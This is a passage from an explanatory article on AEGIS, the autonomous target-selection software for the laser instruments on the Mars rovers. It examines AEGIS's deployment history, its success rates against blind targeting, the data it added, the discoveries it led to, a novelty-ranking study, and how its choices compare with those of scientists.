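For Perseverance, the team could rely partly on the testing for Curiosity, but they also ran new tests in software and on a nearly complete copy of the rover. In 2018, Francis and Estlin expected AEGIS to be available from the start of the mission, but the team did not begin testing it on Mars until sol 383, in March 2022, about 13 months after landing. By then, SuperCam had been firing its laser at rocks since sol 12.

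In the first of these tests, SuperCam only took pictures, according to NASA's *Perseverance Now Selects its Own Targets to Zap*. A picture shows whether the instrument is pointing at the right rock, without any risk from the laser. The team adjusted several settings between tests. On sol 442, 18 May 2022, SuperCam fired its laser at AEGIS targets for the first time.

Brand says the team deployed this first version, which they nicknamed AEGIS-Lite, on sol 442. Francis and colleagues count that sol as a test and say the operations team first used AEGIS on sol 449. Both dates make sense, since the laser test showed that the system worked on Mars, and the team began using it in ordinary planning on sol 449.

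For almost nine months, operators used AEGIS-Lite, which chose targets for the laser but had standard commands and only basic features. The team first used an expanded version, AEGIS-Heavy, on sol 698, in early February 2023. It let operators adjust the settings for both AEGIS and the SuperCam measurements that followed. They could also have SuperCam take visible and infrared spectra along with the laser measurements.

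## How well AEGIS has chosen

### Hitting the wanted material

Estlin and colleagues list Opportunity's first 16 runs. The rover reported up to ten targets per run, and in ten runs all or nearly all the targets were rock. In three runs most or all were false, and in the other three AEGIS found nothing. Estlin and colleagues date this list to March 2010, the month of the first full run, on sol 2172. The last run came 378 sols later, so they probably meant March 2011.

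The results depended heavily on what was in view:

| Scene | Runs | Mainly rock | Mainly false targets | Nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mainly soil | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Unknown (time limit reached) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The perfect score in the first row is partly circular, because the evidence that those scenes contained rock is that AEGIS found some. The soil scenes are a harder test, and AEGIS correctly chose nothing in only two of the five.

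Opportunity took 11 close-ups in these runs, and seven or eight of them show rock. The uncertain one is from sol 2304. Scientists had asked for dark targets, and one of the ten candidates was a dark patch of soil that may have ranked first.

This list counts rocks, whether or not they were the kind scientists wanted. For Curiosity, the AEGIS team published a stricter measure in *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017). Over the last 2.5 km of driving in the study, AEGIS selected the "most desired target material" more than 93 percent of the time, against about 24 percent expected without intelligent targeting. Every observation also returned usable chemistry. NASA JPL presents the 93 percent as the rate for the whole first year and adds figures for sols 1343 to 2830, roughly the first four years of routine use:

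| Period and material | AEGIS | Blind targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2.5 km in the 2017 study, most desired material | over 93% | about 24% |
| Sols 1343–2830, preferred material | over 86% | under 20% |
| Sols 1343–2830, outcrop or other rock | over 90% | under 40% |

The desired material in the 2017 study was outcrop, according to a caption reproduced in *Software on Mars rover allows it to pick research targets autonomously* (Yirka, 2017). *With a Better Brain, Curiosity Mars Rover Picks Its Own Targets* (Emspak, 2017) specifies that the team wanted bedrock from the Murray formation, a banded mudstone that may have settled in ancient lakes, to see whether its chemistry changed over time. So success meant finding bedrock, which is easier than finding one unusual kind of rock among many.

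The 24 percent is an expected rate rather than a count of actual blind shots. It probably reflects how much of the ground within range was bedrock. If bedrock covers a quarter of the ground, a laser fired at a fixed angle should hit it about a quarter of the time. Francis's remark that blind shots hit soil "half the time" implies that they hit rock somewhat more often than NASA JPL's figure of under 40 percent, but it was a rough estimate and may refer to different terrain.

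The 93 percent success rate came from a small sample. The team used AEGIS 54 times between 13 May 2016 and 7 April 2017, and Francis told Popular Science in June 2017 that it had added about 90 locations. With 90 targets, a 93 percent rate means about six misses. Luck could easily shift that rate by five percentage points, but it could not explain the gap between 93 and 24 percent.

AEGIS did somewhat worse over the four years than in the 2017 study, missing the preferred material on up to 14% of targets compared with about 7%. The expected hit rate for blind targeting also fell, which suggests that the preferred material was scarcer in the later terrain. Blind targeting would still have missed at least 80% of the time, so AEGIS avoided more than four fifths of those misses.

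Some of the remaining errors come from shadows. Emspak reports that AEGIS sometimes included a rock's shadow when it outlined the rock. Since AEGIS aims near the middle of the outline, this can shift the laser's aim toward the edge of the rock or off it.

For Perseverance, Francis and colleagues give no success rate beyond saying that AEGIS rarely picks soil.

Blind targeting is also a weak baseline, because it doesn't use the image. Where bedrock is pale, a simple program that aimed at the largest bright patch within range might do much better than 24 percent. The published rates therefore show that using the image helps a great deal, but not how much of the benefit comes from Rockster's outlines and the scoring rule.

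### How much data AEGIS adds

NASA JPL reports that ChemCam's average rose from 255 to 311 laser shots per sol after the team began using AEGIS. It calls this a 25 percent increase, but by those figures the increase is 22 percent. Yirka gives a rise from 256 to 327, or 28 percent, and Wronkiewicz, Lee and colleagues (2023) give the same two numbers in *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures*, citing the 2017 paper. NASA JPL cites Verma (2023) for its figures, so the two "after" averages probably cover different periods.

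ChemCam's milestones provide a check on these averages. By sol 800 it had collected more than 188,000 laser spectra, one per shot, from about 650 targets, or about 290 shots per target, according to *ChemCam activities and discoveries during the nominal mission* (2016). It fired its 500,000th shot on 19 September 2017, around sol 1821, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Pew! Pew! Curiosity's ChemCam zaps a half million Martian rocks* (2017), and its millionth around sol 4302, according to NASA's *Sols 4304-4006* (2024).

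| Sols | Laser shots | Average per sol |
|---|---|---|
| 0–800 | 188,000 | 235 |
| 800–1821 | 312,000 | 306 |
| 1821–4302 | 500,000 | 202 |

The team released AEGIS on sol 1343, about halfway through the middle period. If ChemCam averaged 327 shots per sol from then until sol 1821, it fired about 156,000 shots in that time. That leaves another 156,000 for the 543 sols of the period before the release, or about 287 per sol. On this estimate, ChemCam's firing rate had already risen before the release and rose only another 14 percent afterward.

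The same arithmetic gives an average of 256 shots per sol from landing to sol 1343. This matches the published "before" figure, so the team probably compared AEGIS's first year with the whole mission up to that point, including the slower early part.

After sol 1821 the average fell to about 200, although the team was still using AEGIS. AEGIS is unlikely to have caused the fall, since it mostly runs when people can't aim the laser. ChemCam's rate also depends on how much power the rover has, how often it drives, and how much time the other instruments need, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AEGIS from these factors.

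Counting targets is more direct. If each of the 90 or so locations that AEGIS had added by June 2017 received the usual 290 shots, they account for about 67 shots per sol, more than the estimated rise of 40. Part of the difference is probably due to AEGIS replacing blind shots, and people may also have chosen fewer targets themselves.

The clearest figures for Perseverance come from the 83-sol drive mentioned earlier, from Bunsen Peak to Bright Angel on sols 1092 to 1175. AEGIS chose 56 of the 112 laser targets. According to Francis and colleagues, it chose at least half of the targets in 35 of the 48 plans and all of them in 12. Without AEGIS, the rover would probably have crossed some of this ground without taking any laser measurements, unless the team had gone back to blind targeting or given up driving time.

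This stretch was unusually favorable to AEGIS because the rover was driving so much. When the rover stays in one place to study it, people can choose most of the targets from images they already have. The stretch took up about a tenth of the sols between AEGIS's first laser shots on Perseverance and late September 2024, but produced a third of the 170 targets AEGIS had chosen by then.

AEGIS can also be useful when communications fail. In spring 2026, data from Curiosity arrived too late for the team to plan sols 4852 and 4853 in the normal way. Schwenzer (2026), who led the geology team that day, recalls in *Mars Curiosity Blog Sols 4852-4858* that they didn't know exactly where the rover was. They planned two AEGIS measurements and some observations of the atmosphere, all of which could go ahead without a picture of the rover's surroundings.

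### What the extra measurements led to

On Curiosity's sol 1612, ChemCam measured more chlorine in a target chosen by AEGIS than it had ever recorded before. According to NASA JPL, this result and a target on sol 1662 with unusual amounts of phosphorus, manganese and iron prompted the science team to investigate further. High chlorine in Gale Crater's bedrock can be a sign of rock salt, which forms when salty water evaporates.

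Perseverance's best-known case came on sol 910, when SuperCam measured a target AEGIS had chosen and detected silica-rich material that had formed in an ancient hydrothermal system, where hot water moves through rock. It was the first such material detected in Jezero crater. Beck and colleagues published the result in 2025.

AEGIS had no data on either rock's chlorine or silica before the laser fired, so it could not have chosen them for their unusual chemistry. The discoveries support taking more measurements in more places, and blind targeting could also have made them if it had hit the same rocks by chance. They are also a handful of successes out of almost 900 targets on the two rovers. Showing that AEGIS finds unusual chemistry more often than people do would require comparing the rates for both groups of targets.

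Most of the benefit is less dramatic. Francis and Estlin explain that AEGIS results sometimes reach Earth in time to guide the next sol's plan. If a site has three types of rock and AEGIS has already measured one, the team can concentrate on the other two. More closely spaced measurements also help studies of how the chemistry varies along the route. In the Murray formation work, which was one such study, AEGIS could take many of the repetitive measurements while the team used its planning time for other work.

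AEGIS can also save the team time, even when its targets turn out to be dull. In one case NASA JPL describes, SuperCam data from AEGIS targets showed that the rocks near Perseverance lacked the chemistry the team was looking for, so the team drove on without spending time collecting a sample. On sol 2550 of Opportunity's mission, AEGIS photographed large boulders that the scientists wanted to see. Estlin and colleagues say that already having the pictures left more of the next plan for driving and other observations.

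### Missing the unexpected

A target profile describes what scientists already know they want, so AEGIS may pass over something new. *Novelty-Driven Onboard Targeting for Mars Rovers* (Wagstaff, Francis and colleagues, 2020) tested this on images that Curiosity had taken for AEGIS. Francis, the lead engineer for AEGIS on Curiosity, reviewed the targets that Rockster had outlined and marked those that had not appeared in earlier navigation images and that the science team might have found novel or interesting. The marked targets included pale veins, unusually dark material, rough surfaces and plate-like layers exposed by erosion.

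Francis marked 108 targets from sols 1343 to 1703 as novel, and at least one novel target appeared on 28 of those sols. For each of the 28, Wagstaff and colleagues had several programs rank all the targets in the image, then counted how many novel ones were in the top two. They chose two because AEGIS usually measures only one or two targets per run. The highest possible total was 54 rather than 56, because two sols had only one novel target.

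AEGIS scored 23, compared with an average of 14.5 for ranking the targets at random. Isolation Forest, the best novelty program, scored 34. It compares each target with those from earlier sols by repeatedly dividing the collection at a random value of a random feature, such as brightness or perimeter. A target unlike the others ends up alone after only a few divisions, so it counts as novel.

AEGIS was not built to find novel targets, and Wagstaff and colleagues included it only to see how the existing system would do. It probably beat random choice because the targets the team wants are sometimes also novel. On sol 1400, for example, the team had set AEGIS to look for bright outcrop. The one novel target was pale bedrock, and AEGIS ranked it in its top two.

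Isolation Forest achieved its best score with nine features that AEGIS already calculates, so it would not need a new camera or a new way of finding rocks. But with only simple statistics about each target's brightness, it found 23 novel targets, the same number as AEGIS. Wagstaff and colleagues tried 12 combinations of program and features, with scores from 21 to 34. The best of the 12 would probably do a little worse on new sols than on these 28. The team had not yet checked whether the programs would run fast enough on Curiosity's processor or fit in its memory.

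The test covers only sols with something novel in view. On an ordinary sol, a program that ranks by novelty still puts some target first, and that target may be unusual for a bad reason. Wagstaff and colleagues found that some programs favored outlines in which Rockster had merged several rocks. On sol 1685, several programs chose a rock that had the right kind of layers but was far away and partly covered in sand, so the laser would probably have hit sand.

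All the programs also chose from Rockster's outlines, so the test excluded anything novel that Rockster had missed. The answers came from one person's judgment of how things looked, and a rock that looks ordinary can have remarkable chemistry.

Wagstaff and colleagues suggest using novelty alongside the existing profiles. For example, the rover could measure one target of each kind after a drive. If there is time for only one, it could choose the novel target when that target's score passes a set threshold. Without a threshold, the team would lose a measurement of the material it wanted every time the rover could measure only one target, even on sols when nothing new was in view.

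### Comparison with people

The 93 percent figure in the 2017 paper measures how often AEGIS chose the requested type of material, though Popular Science reported it as how often AEGIS chose the same target as a human would have. If an image contains 20 patches of bedrock, AEGIS succeeds by picking any of them, while a geologist might strongly prefer one with a vein or a visible boundary between layers. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *AI for Science in Space* that the result measures "delivery of requested material, not discovery accuracy".

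Scientists and AEGIS each chose 56 targets on the drive to Bright Angel, and SuperCam measured both groups in the same way, but the results can't show which chose better either. The scientists had more time, could study other images of the site, and were often choosing among different rocks.

Wang and colleagues argue that a fair comparison must give people the same images and the same time to decide. Such a test would not need a rover, because the navigation images are in a public archive and Curiosity sends back the outlines and target profile from each run. Scientists could look at an image for a few minutes, with the same goal the team gave AEGIS, and pick one or two rocks for the laser. Other scientists could then rate both sets of choices without knowing which were AEGIS's. Francis's work for the novelty study came fairly close to this, but the task was to mark everything that looked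 new, not to choose a rock to measure.

The result would matter most when the team is deciding whether to stay at a site for another sol. Delaying the next drive so that scientists could pick the targets would sometimes be worthwhile if they chose much better rocks than AEGIS from the same images. If their choices were about as good as AEGIS's, the rover could more often measure what AEGIS picked and move on.
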